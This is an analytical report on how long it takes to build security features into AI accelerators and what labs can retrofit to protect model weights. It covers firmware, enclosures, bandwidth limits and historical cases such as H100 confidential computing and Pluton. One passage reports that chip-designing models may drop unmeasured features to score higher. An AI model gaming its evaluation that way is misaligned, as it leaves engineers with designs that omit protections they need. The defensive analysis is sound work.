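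Generations of custom chips overlap in the same way. Tan said in September that Broadcom and Google were developing successive TPU generations to meet demand in 2028 and 2029. Broadcom had only just begun shipping the first Jalapeño chip, but Tan said its successor was approaching tape-out and a third generation was in development.

This limits how quickly OpenAI can learn from its own chips. If it finds a weakness in Jalapeño's circuits after installing the chips in data centres in 2027, the second generation's design will probably already be at the factory. OpenAI could then ask for another stepping or put the fix in the third generation.

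The second generation may also use a newer TSMC process, A16, which supplies power from the back of the chip. *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* attributes this to supply-chain sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Engineers have to redo the layout for a new process anyway, so adding a security circuit at that point takes less extra work than adding one in a revision of an existing chip.

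### Counting back from the SL5 dates

Public evidence on lead times is thinner for merchant chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers how to add hardware that lets AI developers prove how they have used their accelerators. The proposal, known as FlexHEG, needs a secure processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure, so it raises many of the same engineering problems as SL5. A footnote says that NVIDIA does not publicise its design timelines, "but some sources say" that major architecture changes take three years from design to rollout. The paper does not name the sources.

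Three years is plausible compared with Jalapeño's dates, but the footnote is vague about when the period starts and ends. "Design" could include the architecture phase or start after it, and "rollout" could mean the first server or many thousands. Petrie and Aarne use a range of one to four years for adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs, and call it a rough estimate.

They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The longer period matters for a treaty that has to cover almost all advanced accelerators. A lab that wants SL5 needs only enough secure chips for its most sensitive work and can keep using older chips for the rest.

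The next table counts back from two deadlines, the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. The Jalapeño rows use assumed dates of mid-2024 for the start of the programme, February 2025 for the start of initial design, the end of 2026 for first deployment and the end of 2027 for volume. All the dates are approximate.

| Clock | Length | Latest start for end-2028 | Latest start for end-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
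| Jalapeño, initial design to first deployment | 22 months | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Jalapeño, programme start to first deployment | 30 months | June 2026 (passed) | June 2027 |
| Jalapeño, initial design to volume | 34 months | February 2026 (passed) | February 2027 |
| Petrie and Aarne's reported figure, design to rollout | 36 months | December 2025 (passed) | December 2026 |
| Jalapeño, programme start to volume | 42 months | June 2025 (passed) | June 2026 (passed) |

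By December 2026, four of the five start dates for the end of 2028 have passed. Three of them had passed before Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026. For the end of 2029, one start date has passed, and the one based on a 36-month lead time falls this month.

How a lab should measure lead time depends on how many chips it needs and whether the developer already has a chip team. An isolated group of servers for the most sensitive research might need only the first deliveries, but a lab that wants to run much of its automated research at SL5 will need something closer to volume production. A company that has yet to hire a chip team should count from the start of the programme, while OpenAI, which already has one, can count its next generations from initial design.

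If the start date for a deadline has passed, a requirement can still be met in time, but only by a chip whose design is already under way, and such designs exist. With Jalapeño's intervals, a chip for first deployment at the end of 2028 would enter initial design in February 2027 and tape out in November 2027. If a buyer asked for a large new circuit in the first months of 2027, engineers would have a reasonable chance of fitting it in. By the summer the same request would probably delay the chip, and after November the circuit would have to wait for a new stepping or a later generation.

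Reaching volume production by the end of 2028 leaves much less time. Jalapeño's schedule has about 25 months between tape-out and the end of 2027, so a chip on the same schedule would need to tape out in November 2026. OpenAI's second-generation chip might tape out close to that date.

These intervals describe one company's plan, and a vendor with an established supply chain may move faster. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of NVIDIA's Rubin to October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's, and report that Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers in August 2026. That ten-month interval is three months shorter than OpenAI's planned time from tape-out to first deployment, and NVIDIA can probably also increase its output more quickly.

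The standard's statement that hardware security features take years to develop is correct if development is measured until the chips are in use. Even Jalapeño, which OpenAI presents as a record, takes 22 months on the most favourable count. The statement would be wrong if it covered only the work from initial design to tape-out.

### Can AI-assisted design shorten the wait?

OpenAI attributes part of the speed of Jalapeño's development to its own models. It says in the August announcement that AI helped engineers explore different designs and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. It estimates in its later post on chip design that changes proposed by models cut the circuit area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by 10%.

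Space saved in this way could go to security circuits, but OpenAI used it to add computing performance. This is a sensible choice for a company short of computing power, and it shows that AI does not remove the competition for space on the chip.

OpenAI also reports work with AMD in which a model improved parts of AMD's main GPU design by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, compared with versions that engineers had already heavily optimised. OpenAI says this was about a year's progress in less than five months, and that AMD included some of the changes in a chip it has since sent for manufacturing. The comparison covers only improvements to existing circuits, so a whole chip project may not shorten by the same proportion.

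A model that designs circuits may also leave out features that its test does not measure. OpenAI asked five models either to speed up two small open-source processors or to design equivalents from written requirements. The models scored higher when they started from the requirements. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because they left out features, such as performance counters, that did little for the measured speed. Memory locks and key stores would not raise that score either, so engineers who use models this way would have to include security features in the test.

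Security verification is harder to automate than it may appear. In the AMD work, the model used design software to confirm that each rewritten circuit still behaved as before. But a rewrite can also change a circuit's timing or power use, which might help a side-channel attack, and checking only the outputs would miss this.

Hasan and colleagues used an automated AI workflow for much of their analysis of the NVDLA module. The workflow listed what needed protection, described possible attacks and wrote the tests. They conclude that AI can significantly speed up verification, but that engineers still have to back its output with simulation and formal proof. Their case covers a single module with a simple missing check, while an SL5 chip would need evidence that many protections work together against attackers with years of preparation.

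They also cite earlier research showing that when engineers are slow to identify what needs protection, fixes often come after manufacture, when they cost far more. Faster design could make this worse for an outside buyer. If a vendor cuts the time between initial design and tape-out from 18 months to nine, the buyer has half as long to notice that a requirement is missing.

After tape-out, AI helps with software. OpenAI says that within two months its models and engineers got three open-weight models from outside the original production plan running well on Jalapeño. This shortens bring-up, but the factory doesn't print layers any faster, and reliability tests must still run long enough to reveal faults that appear only with time. Supplies may also hold back production, however fast the design is. On its call, Broadcom named advanced wafers, the boards inside chip packages and high-bandwidth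 memory as possible bottlenecks.

If AI halved the 16 months between Jalapeño's first hiring and its tape-out, the time to first deployment would fall from 30 months to 22, and the time to volume from 42 to 34. Even if design took no time, under OpenAI's plan it would still take about 13 months to get from tape-out to first deployment and 25 to volume.

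## What can be added after a chip has been made?

A lab that cannot wait two or three years for new silicon has to protect the accelerators it already owns. Firmware and software updates can reach those chips soonest. The lab can also replace a card beside the accelerator, lock the server in an enclosure that reacts to intruders, or limit how fast data can leave the building. Measures further from the chip need less help from the vendor, but they also control less of what happens inside the chip.

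### Firmware updates

Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Some of these cores run a system processor with access to everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware on that processor might be able to lock out the host, as Ascend-CC does, if the chip has circuits that enforce the lock.

Firmware updates can also correct mistakes in earlier firmware. A chip with rollback protection stores the lowest version number it will accept and refuses anything older. Without this protection, an attacker could reinstall an old version that has a known flaw but still carries the vendor's valid signature.

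A lab cannot write this firmware alone, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by its vendor. However, other companies make some of the components around the accelerator, so updating a network card, for example, may require only its maker's cooperation.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting blog post, gives the shortest timetable for firmware. It suggests that basic measures are possible within months, counting from early 2026, but without strong security guarantees. The firmware still relies on the boot ROM and circuits beneath it. An attacker with physical access can also make some chips accept firmware that the vendor never signed, unless the designers included protections against this.

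### Host software and fused kernels

Software in the CPU's protected environment can keep a signed record of which programs and data the server loaded. Petrie and Aarne think this could be deployed relatively quickly but would probably not be secure against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access. The record also does not prevent other software from running on the same accelerators. To protect model weights, a lab also needs a key server that releases the decryption key only to the approved environment.

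A lab can also restrict which programs the accelerator runs. A model normally runs as a long series of small programs called kernels. One kernel might multiply two matrices, the next rescale the result and another copy it elsewhere. The host starts each kernel and specifies where in memory it reads and writes, so a compromised host could still leak data by combining approved kernels.

Fusing kernels keeps intermediate results inside the chip and gives the host fewer chances to intervene. Developers already do this for speed, because it reduces memory traffic.

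Fusing also makes it easier to verify that the approved kernels leak nothing, as Thiergart and colleagues want. Suppose a lab approves 100 small kernels. A host could arrange them in 10²⁰ sequences of ten, far too many to examine one by one. With five fused kernels, there are fewer than 10 million. A real verification would also have to cover the memory addresses the host supplies. It would reason about what each kernel can read and write instead of listing every sequence, but that reasoning is also simpler with fewer kernels.

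The disadvantage is that the lab's engineers have more work. They may have to rewrite and reverify a kernel whenever researchers change the model. A model spread over many chips has to exchange data during its calculations, so the kernel must either handle the communication itself or stop for it. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings would need their own verified kernels. The standard includes no estimate of how long this would take, but verification will probably take longer than writing the kernels.

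Fused kernels reduce the need for vendor engagement but do not remove it, contrary to what Thiergart and colleagues say. A lab can write and verify the kernels without its vendor, but the restriction works only if the accelerator refuses to run any other program. A chip that lacks this check would need new firmware from its vendor. On an H100, the CPU's protected environment could do the checking instead, but the lab would then depend on the CPU, which the standard is meant to avoid.

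### New cards beside an old chip

The next option is to add hardware around the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne compare retrofitted and integrated versions of the secure processor in their FlexHEG proposal. The same kind of hardware could encrypt traffic and help protect weights, although protecting weights is not FlexHEG's main purpose.

A processor integrated into the main die is difficult to bypass because an attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip. The factory makes the processor and the rest of the chip together, so nobody can divert chips before the processor is added. But this approach requires the accelerator's designer to cooperate, probably takes years, and doesn't help chips already in use.

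Another company could build a retrofitted processor with less help from the chip's designer, and perhaps adapt it to several kinds of accelerator. Its main weakness is that an attacker can more easily separate it from the chip it is meant to guard. To make this harder, Petrie and Aarne propose putting both devices inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor also needs its own secure supply chain.

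The network card, which connects a server to the wider network, may be the most promising component for companies other than the chipmaker to modify. Modern versions carry up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and can encrypt data at that speed. They also have processors that could run new security checks. Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, so replacing them is feasible. However, large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to change.

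A secure network card protects data from someone who taps the cables between servers, but it does not protect NVLink traffic, which can reach 900 GB per second on the H100.

The GPU's own compute cores might be able to encrypt that traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte:

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second

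This is about 3% of the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. They suggest that modified kernels might do such work, though someone would first have to find a safe way to deliver the keys. The 3% figure is probably too low for existing chips, because the H100 reaches its peak rate with circuits designed for multiplying matrices, and encryption uses different operations. It is better read as an estimate of the overhead with dedicated circuits.

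A management controller is easier to replace than a network card. It supervises the server, for example by monitoring power use, and in some designs it sits on a plug-in module that a data centre can swap without changing the motherboard. The accelerator's speed depends little on the controller, so a new version is less likely to disrupt the accelerator's work. But the model's data does not pass through the controller, so it can't directly block theft of that data, and an attacker may be able to feed it false readings.

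Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete FlexHEG system could be deployed in two to four years if it is easy to integrate with existing hardware. Otherwise, it would have to wait for new accelerators. The two-to-four-year estimate is no faster than the 22 to 42 months that the different counts give for Jalapeño, but it compares well with the 3.7 to 7.9 years that integrated hardware would take to displace older chips across frontier AI. A lack of funding may also delay deployment. Petrie and Aarne describe a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, whereas *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports about $4 million in funding in November 2024 and no active FlexHEG projects since progress stalled.

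### Enclosures that detect intruders

An enclosure can protect an accelerator against taps and probes that firmware would not detect. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. This may be enough to enforce a treaty but is less useful for protecting a lab's model weights, because the lab would learn of a theft only after the thief had them. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the intrusion and immediately erases the data and keys. Its sensors need a battery to keep working if someone unplugs the server.

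The enclosure can surround one chip, a server or a rack. A rack-sized enclosure covers the cables between the accelerators inside it, so it can partly make up for missing interconnect encryption. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who gets into one can reach many accelerators, and a single fault may force the lab to open it. To avoid opening it, the lab could include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. This is easier in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

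Cooling is another difficulty. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards.

O'Gara and colleagues also warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every ten years, the lab would get nearly three a day. Each alarm could erase the keys on a machine in the middle of a training run.

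Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers, the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, can probably defeat the best enclosures available. They count four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, and nobody has publicly broken any of the four. An enclosure is therefore more useful inside a guarded building, where an intruder has little time and few tools. Thiergart and colleagues already require such a building, with shielded racks and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas.

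Petrie and Aarne say a basic tamper-evident enclosure for AI accelerators might be ready in one to three years. They give no date for an enclosure that could erase its contents before a state attacker reached them. Start-ups such as Tamper Sec are developing physical protection for existing servers, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found little public information about how secure this protection is.

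### A limit on outbound bandwidth

A lab can also slow the theft of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive models in a Weight Enclave, an isolated group of systems in a single facility, with hardware at its boundary that limits how fast data can leave. The limit holds even if an attacker controls every host and accelerator inside. It works because the weights are far larger than most of a model's answers.

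The minimum time needed to move a model's weights out is their size divided by the permitted rate. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies 2 TB. The table below shows how long moving that model would take at different rates, and how much text each rate allows, at about four bytes per token. The standard gives no figure for the limit, so these rates are only examples.

| Outbound rate | Time to move 2 TB | Text output, tokens per second |
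|---|---|---|
| 100 GB per second (one fast network card, no limit) | 20 seconds | 25 billion |
| 10 MB per second | 2.3 days | 2.5 million |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 250,000 |
| 100 KB per second | 231 days | 25,000 |
| 10 KB per second | 6.3 years | 2,500 |

A lab should allow a margin when relying on these times. An attacker could cut the 231 days to 58 by compressing the weights from 16 bits per parameter to four, with some loss of model quality. If the attacker also controlled four enclaves holding the same model, each could leak a different quarter of the compressed weights, and the theft would take about two weeks. However, an attacker who used only a tenth of the permitted rate to avoid notice would need ten times as long.

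The limit also restricts legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, the same limit allows ten times as many answers. Training across several sites is harder to fit within the limit, because a full update to the 2 TB model could be as large as the model itself and would also take 231 days to send at 100 KB per second. The standard would have labs carry such data between sites on encrypted drives.

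Small secrets can easily get past a limit on network bandwidth. At 100 KB per second, a 32-byte encryption key takes about a third of a millisecond to send, and a thief who had already copied an encrypted drive would need only that key to unlock it. Research ideas can also be short, and an attacker might use a model's answers to train an imitation. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from physically carrying out a drive.

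Installing the limit requires no change to the accelerator and no help from its vendor. The standard includes no time estimate for installation, but reorganising the work inside the enclave is probably harder than adding the device. The limit looks like the most valuable retrofit for a lab that fears remote theft of its weights.

### Flaws that vendors could not fully repair

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that firmware updates can fix some flaws, but usually not those in the hardware. Flaws in security features are common. The paper cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

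Spectre and Meltdown, the best-known hardware flaws, became public in January 2018 and affected most modern processors. They could expose secrets because processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. The first defences were software patches and updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, according to Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*. Those defences slowed processors down. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) studies the slowdown on high-performance computers, whose users are especially sensitive to it.

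Five years later, *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) found that engineers had got Meltdown-type flaws under control, but that Spectre-type flaws were far more resistant. Hardware vendors had adopted some of the proposed defences, but the combination in common use covered only a small subset of the known variants and substantially reduced speed. Designers can therefore try again to remove a flaw in a new chip, but they may not succeed.

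Some NVIDIA Tegra mobile processors released before 2016 have a flaw in their boot ROM (US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*). NVIDIA acknowledged in its *Security Notice* (2018) that someone with physical access could bypass the check on the first code the chip executes and run unverified software. The attack did not work remotely, and NVIDIA knew of no malicious use.

Device makers could still reduce the danger. Cisco (2018) released an update for its affected products that permanently disabled the recovery mode through which an attacker could reach the flaw. The faulty code stayed in the chip, but disabling the mode worked because the products did not need it. An accelerator needs the code that checks its firmware every time it starts, so if that code were flawed, there might be nothing the maker could safely disable.

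In 2025, the vendors' own policy was part of the obstacle. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on the protected environments of recent Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack could extract private signing keys, but that there was no evidence that anyone had used it in practice. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine.

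Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD took the same view of its own products and, according to The Hacker News, planned no mitigations. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these are likely to be expensive. A lab that uses these processors has to keep attackers away from the server or choose accelerators that do not rely on the CPU for their security.

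### What replacement costs

If neither a patch nor an outer layer is good enough, the remaining option is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with 4 million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. They chose 4 million because NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to one estimate. The total excludes installation and lost working time.

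This is the cost of replacing a large part of the world's stock of accelerators, as a treaty might require. A lab that needs 10,000 secure accelerators for its most sensitive research would pay $300 million at the same price per chip, and could move the old chips to less sensitive work. For a company that spends billions on computing, the larger problem may be that no corrected chip exists yet.

### When retrofits are enough

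There is a good case for relying on retrofits against many threats. An attacker who breaks in over the network has to get the weights out the same way, and a strict bandwidth limit can make this take years even if the accelerator's own protections fail. Guards and enclosures make physical attacks harder. O'Gara and colleagues regard retrofits as especially valuable because unprotected chips keep accumulating while designers work on new ones. Baker and colleagues add that separate devices avoid having to trade security against speed and an early release in the accelerator's design. Both papers are mainly about verifying how people use AI chips, but their arguments also apply to theft.

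The case for retrofitting is weaker against SL5's attacker, who may have people inside the building and years to prepare. It also varies across the six features. Enclosures can provide some tamper protection from outside the chip, although a state may defeat them. A rack-sized enclosure and secure network cards can cover most of the links between accelerators. Firmware and fused kernels can provide much of the execution integrity verification if the boot ROM already checks the first code correctly.

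Nothing added after manufacture can adequately replace a root of trust built into the chip. A security module on the board could hold a key and sign reports, but the key would identify the module rather than the accelerator. An attacker might connect the module to a different accelerator and obtain the same signature. Attestation added this way would have the same weakness, because it needs a key that belongs to the accelerator itself.

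Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator also has no proven substitute. A bridge from the CPU fails if the attacker controls the CPU's protected environment. Petrie and Aarne's interlock, still a research proposal, is a device that would sit on the only path into the accelerator and could block forbidden requests from the host. On an H100, it would have to handle up to 128 GB per second, and it would need an enclosure that an attacker could not bypass.

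A lab that owns NVIDIA's current GPUs already has some of the necessary circuits, so it is in a better position than these gaps suggest. It most needs firmware from NVIDIA that lets the GPU control those circuits without trusting the CPU, if the existing silicon allows it.

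## How did earlier security features get from request to chip?

NVIDIA has previously used new firmware to add protection to a finished GPU. According to PC Perspective's *Confidential GPU Computing, NVIDIA’s Cloud Gets An Azure Lining* (2022), NVIDIA and Microsoft were inviting customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud to try confidential computing on the A100. NVIDIA had launched that chip in 2020 without the feature. The firmware provided only part of the protection, and the full version needed circuits that arrived with the next generation of chips. Memory tagging in Arm processors and Microsoft's Pluton security processor also took years to reach users, even though the companies that wanted them helped design them.

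### A cloud company designs a safer GPU

In October 2018, a team from Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon published *Graviton*, a design for a GPU that could protect data from its own driver. The driver runs on the host and normally has complete control over the GPU's memory (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018). It writes the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, so an attacker who takes over the driver can map a victim's memory into another program and read it there.

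Graviton moves this power to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives instructions from the host. The driver can still control where data goes, but it must send the command processor a request to change the page tables. The command processor records which program owns each page of memory and rejects any request that would give one program another's page. It also clears a page before reassigning it. The record takes 64 bits for every 4 KB page, or 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory, about 0.2% of the total.

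Volos and his co-authors tried to make the design cheap for a chip company to adopt. They confined the changes to components such as the command processor and the controller for the link to the host, and left the compute cores and memory controller alone. This was possible because they trusted the memory inside the GPU's package and so did not encrypt it, which would have used up capacity and bandwidth. NVIDIA later left this memory unencrypted in the H100 too.

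No GPU had the proposed circuits, so the team emulated them on an NVIDIA Titan Black, with the host doing some of the command processor's work. They reported overheads of 17% to 33% on three programs, two that trained small neural networks and one that priced financial options. For the 17% figure, which was for an image classifier, they assumed that the GPU has a hardware engine for decrypting commands. Without one, training the classifier took 53% longer. The engine would cut the time to decrypt a command from 3 microseconds to about 30 nanoseconds, which matters because this program sends the GPU many short tasks.

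Copying data securely was also slow. A 64 MB transfer took 177 milliseconds instead of 11. Volos and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a lack of hardware support for encryption on the GPU and for hashing on the CPU. Graviton therefore gave chip companies both a design and an idea of which circuits would be worth adding.

The team left two problems for later: protecting work spread across several GPUs, and removing the need for a protected environment on the CPU. NVIDIA addressed the first with Blackwell's link encryption, described earlier. In August 2025, almost seven years after Graviton, NVIDIA still required a protected environment on the CPU.

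### How NVIDIA built the feature

*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1 about an October 2025 workshop, says NVIDIA began researching confidential computing on GPUs six years earlier, around 2019, because one customer asked for it. The post does not name the customer, but Microsoft fits the dates. In a post written the year after the A100 preview, Microsoft says it had worked with NVIDIA on the problem for three years, so their collaboration probably began around 2020. This is suggestive, but it does not prove that Microsoft was the customer or that Graviton prompted the request.

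The NVIDIA engineers who developed the feature trace the technical idea to copy protection for films. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a protected region of memory for decoded video frames. A special display engine could send the frames to a screen, but any other engine that read from the region would stop with an error if it tried to write anywhere else. The engineers wondered whether the same mechanism could protect computation.

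On the A100, new firmware could create a protected region. Only one small security processor could both read from this region and write data out of it, and it encrypted all data leaving the region. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes how the processor worked with the driver on the host to encrypt transfers in both directions.

Ampere Protected Memory, named after the A100's generation, kept data secret but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. NVIDIA chose the name to avoid suggesting that the feature was full confidential computing. Microsoft contributed protected virtual machines, a cloud for testing the system, and customers who could give feedback. In *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*, Microsoft called the collaboration a "first step".

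The next generation, Hopper, is the most revealing test of the claim that requirements have to reach a vendor during the architecture phase. By the engineers' account, they asked for the circuits late in the development of the H100's hardware, and other teams at NVIDIA found a way to include them. The additions were substantial, including the encryption engines and the barrier against the host described earlier, as well as a similar barrier against other GPUs.

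Hopper's new features, according to NVIDIA, also include a root of trust on the die and a boot process that records measurements for attestation. Earlier generations had introduced encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against attacks that deliberately cause faults.

This contradicts the strictest reading of the SL5 standard, since a vendor can evidently accept a large security requirement after the architecture phase. But the request came from NVIDIA's own engineers, who knew the design, had a working prototype on the A100, and had access to the teams whose schedules they were about to disrupt. An outside developer with a list of requirements would have been in a much weaker position. The engineers do not say how long remained before tape-out, so "late" could mean several months or only a few weeks.

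H100 customers still had to wait for software. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the confidential-computing software vendor Edgeless Systems, says the chip reached the market in late 2022 but NVIDIA's software did not support the feature until July 2023. NVIDIA had to write new firmware, adapt its driver and set up attestation. Even then it offered only early access, because it wanted to improve performance and allow more time for security problems to emerge.

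Nertney and Mandakolathur date the general-access version of their white paper to February 2024, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, a list of the company's blog posts, dates the public announcement to 25 April. According to NVIDIA, general access covered virtual machines with a single GPU. Microsoft benefited from collaborating early. Its *Preview* (2023) invited Azure customers to sign up for H100s with confidential computing in November 2023, and Su's NVIDIA blog post *Now in General Availability* calls Azure the first cloud provider to offer them.

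### What Blackwell and Rubin added

Hopper left a bottleneck between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU could not read the protected virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypted the data and placed it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU then copied and decrypted it. In 2023, the speed of encryption on the CPU limited transfers to about 4 GB per second, although the link could carry far more. At that speed, filling a GPU's 80 GB of memory takes at least 20 seconds. This limit seriously slows work that moves a lot of data and does little computation with it.

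Blackwell has circuits that encrypt data as it crosses this link, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that using them requires a CPU that supports the same protocols, as must any switch between the CPU and GPU, along with suitable firmware and drivers. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024, but in August 2025 the white paper still described inline encryption as a future alternative in one passage, and NVIDIA's release notes listed Blackwell's single-GPU mode with a bounce buffer.

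The protected area has grown with each generation, from part of one A100's memory to a whole H100 and then, at least in Blackwell's design, to eight GPUs. NVIDIA now markets confidential computing for a full 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack. A developer whose model needed many GPUs therefore had to wait much longer than one whose model fitted on a single chip, even if both had made the same request in 2019.

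### Memory tagging in Arm processors

Memory tagging protects against a common type of bug in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Attackers use such bugs to take control of phones and computers. Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in almost all smartphones, announced its Memory Tagging Extension in September 2018. Google helped design the extension and said in 2019 that it would support it throughout Android.

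The processor gives each 16-byte block of memory a four-bit tag. A program's pointer, the value that holds a memory address, also carries a tag. When the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and reports an error if they differ. If the program frees a block, the software can change the block's tag so that an old pointer to it no longer matches. There are 16 possible tags, so a random guess succeeds one time in 16. Storing four bits for every 128 bits of data takes about 3% of the tagged memory.

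Arm announced its first processor cores with tagging in May 2021, and phones with those cores went on sale around the start of 2022. But the first phone to offer the feature to its users was Google's Pixel 8, in October 2023, and only as an option for developers. Besides a suitable core, tagging requires the rest of the chip to handle the tags and the operating system's memory allocator to assign them. App developers may also have to fix bugs that tag checking exposes.

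Apple concluded that Arm's original extension was useful for finding bugs but had weaknesses as a defence against attackers. In one mode, for example, the processor reports a wrong tag only some time after the access, which gives an attacker a chance to act first. Apple therefore worked with Arm on an enhanced specification, which Arm released in 2022. The iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, launched in September 2025, were the first iPhones to use it. It is part of a protection that Apple says took about five years to develop.

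Apple designed the chip, the operating system and the phone, so it could prepare them together. It turned the protection on by default for the core of the operating system and dozens of other programs. It also accepted a larger chip area, slower performance and higher memory use, which a merchant vendor would have had to justify to many customers. An AI developer with its own accelerator is in a similar position to Apple, although it usually depends on an implementation partner for part of the design.

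### Microsoft's Pluton security processor

Pluton is a small security processor that stores encryption keys and checks a computer's software as it starts. Many PCs used to do this with a separate chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). An attacker with physical access could tap the wires between the TPM and the CPU, so Microsoft wanted to put the security processor inside the CPU. It had already used this approach in 2013 in the Xbox One games console, whose main chip was made by AMD.

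Microsoft announced Pluton for Windows PCs in November 2020, together with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Microsoft contributed the design and the firmware, and planned to deliver updates through Windows. PCs with Pluton in their AMD or Qualcomm processors went on sale in 2022. Intel's first processors with Pluton, the Core Ultra 200V series, came out in September 2024.

The PC makers were less enthusiastic than the announcement had suggested. Lenovo switched Pluton off by default on its first ThinkPads that had it, and Dell said in 2022 that Pluton did not fit its approach to hardware security. In 2024, Microsoft launched Copilot+ PCs, a category of Windows computers for running AI features, and said that all of them would have Pluton enabled by default. By then, four years after the announcement, Pluton was in all three companies' chips, but Microsoft had needed a new category of product to get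 PC makers to turn it on.

### Comparing the intervals

Each lead time in the table below runs from a public event, except the A100's, which runs from the customer's reported request because no other starting point is available.

| Feature | Clock starts | First suitable chip | First offered to users | Start to chip | Start to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial protection on the A100 | About 2019, customer's request | 2020, using existing circuits | March 2022, invited customers | About 1 year | About 3 years |
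| Confidential computing on the H100 | October 2018, Graviton | Late 2022 | July 2023, early access | About 4 years | 4 years 9 months |
| Arm's original memory tagging | September 2018, announcement | About the start of 2022 | October 2023, Pixel 8 | More than 3 years | 5 years 1 month |
| Enhanced memory tagging | 2022, specification | September 2025 | September 2025, on by default | About 3 years | About 3 years |
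| Pluton from AMD and Qualcomm | November 2020, announcement | 2022 | 2022 | Less than 2 years | Less than 2 years |
| Pluton from Intel | November 2020, announcement | September 2024 | September 2024 | 3 years 10 months | 3 years 10 months |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Graviton was a research paper that nobody at NVIDIA had promised to implement, whereas AMD had agreed to include Pluton before Microsoft announced it and had probably started work. If the H100's lead time is measured from the customer's request in about 2019, it falls from four years to about three, close to the 36 months that Petrie and Aarne report for major changes at NVIDIA.

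Some features also took longer to provide useful protection than the table suggests. The H100's took another seven to nine months to go from early access to general access, and the Pixel 8's was a setting meant for developers that most owners never turned on.

### What caused the delays

Design time explains part of the wait. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who developed a software system called Honeycomb, complain that many proposals for protecting GPUs need hardware changes with "a long lead time". They tried to avoid the wait by analysing GPU programs before running them. But the H100's engineers added their security circuits at a late stage, so designing those circuits cannot have taken the whole period from 2019 to 2022. Much of that time probably went on deciding what the feature should do and trying out a partial version on the A100.

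AMD's experience with Pluton suggests that a chipmaker's earlier work also affects how soon a feature ships. AMD had already built a version of Pluton into the Xbox One's chip, and it delivered a PC processor with Pluton more than two years before Intel did. Microsoft had announced the project with both companies, so Microsoft's readiness does not explain the gap. Intel may also have had a longer design cycle or less reason to replace its existing security features. The dates alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

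Unfinished software delayed some features after the chips were ready. H100 buyers had the circuits for more than half a year before they could use them, and phone buyers had processor cores with tagging for almost two years before they could use it. Apple avoided this delay by releasing the chip and the software together. A buyer who negotiates only for circuits could therefore receive the right chip and still be unable to use the protection, so the agreement with the vendor also needs dates for the firmware, drivers and attestation service.

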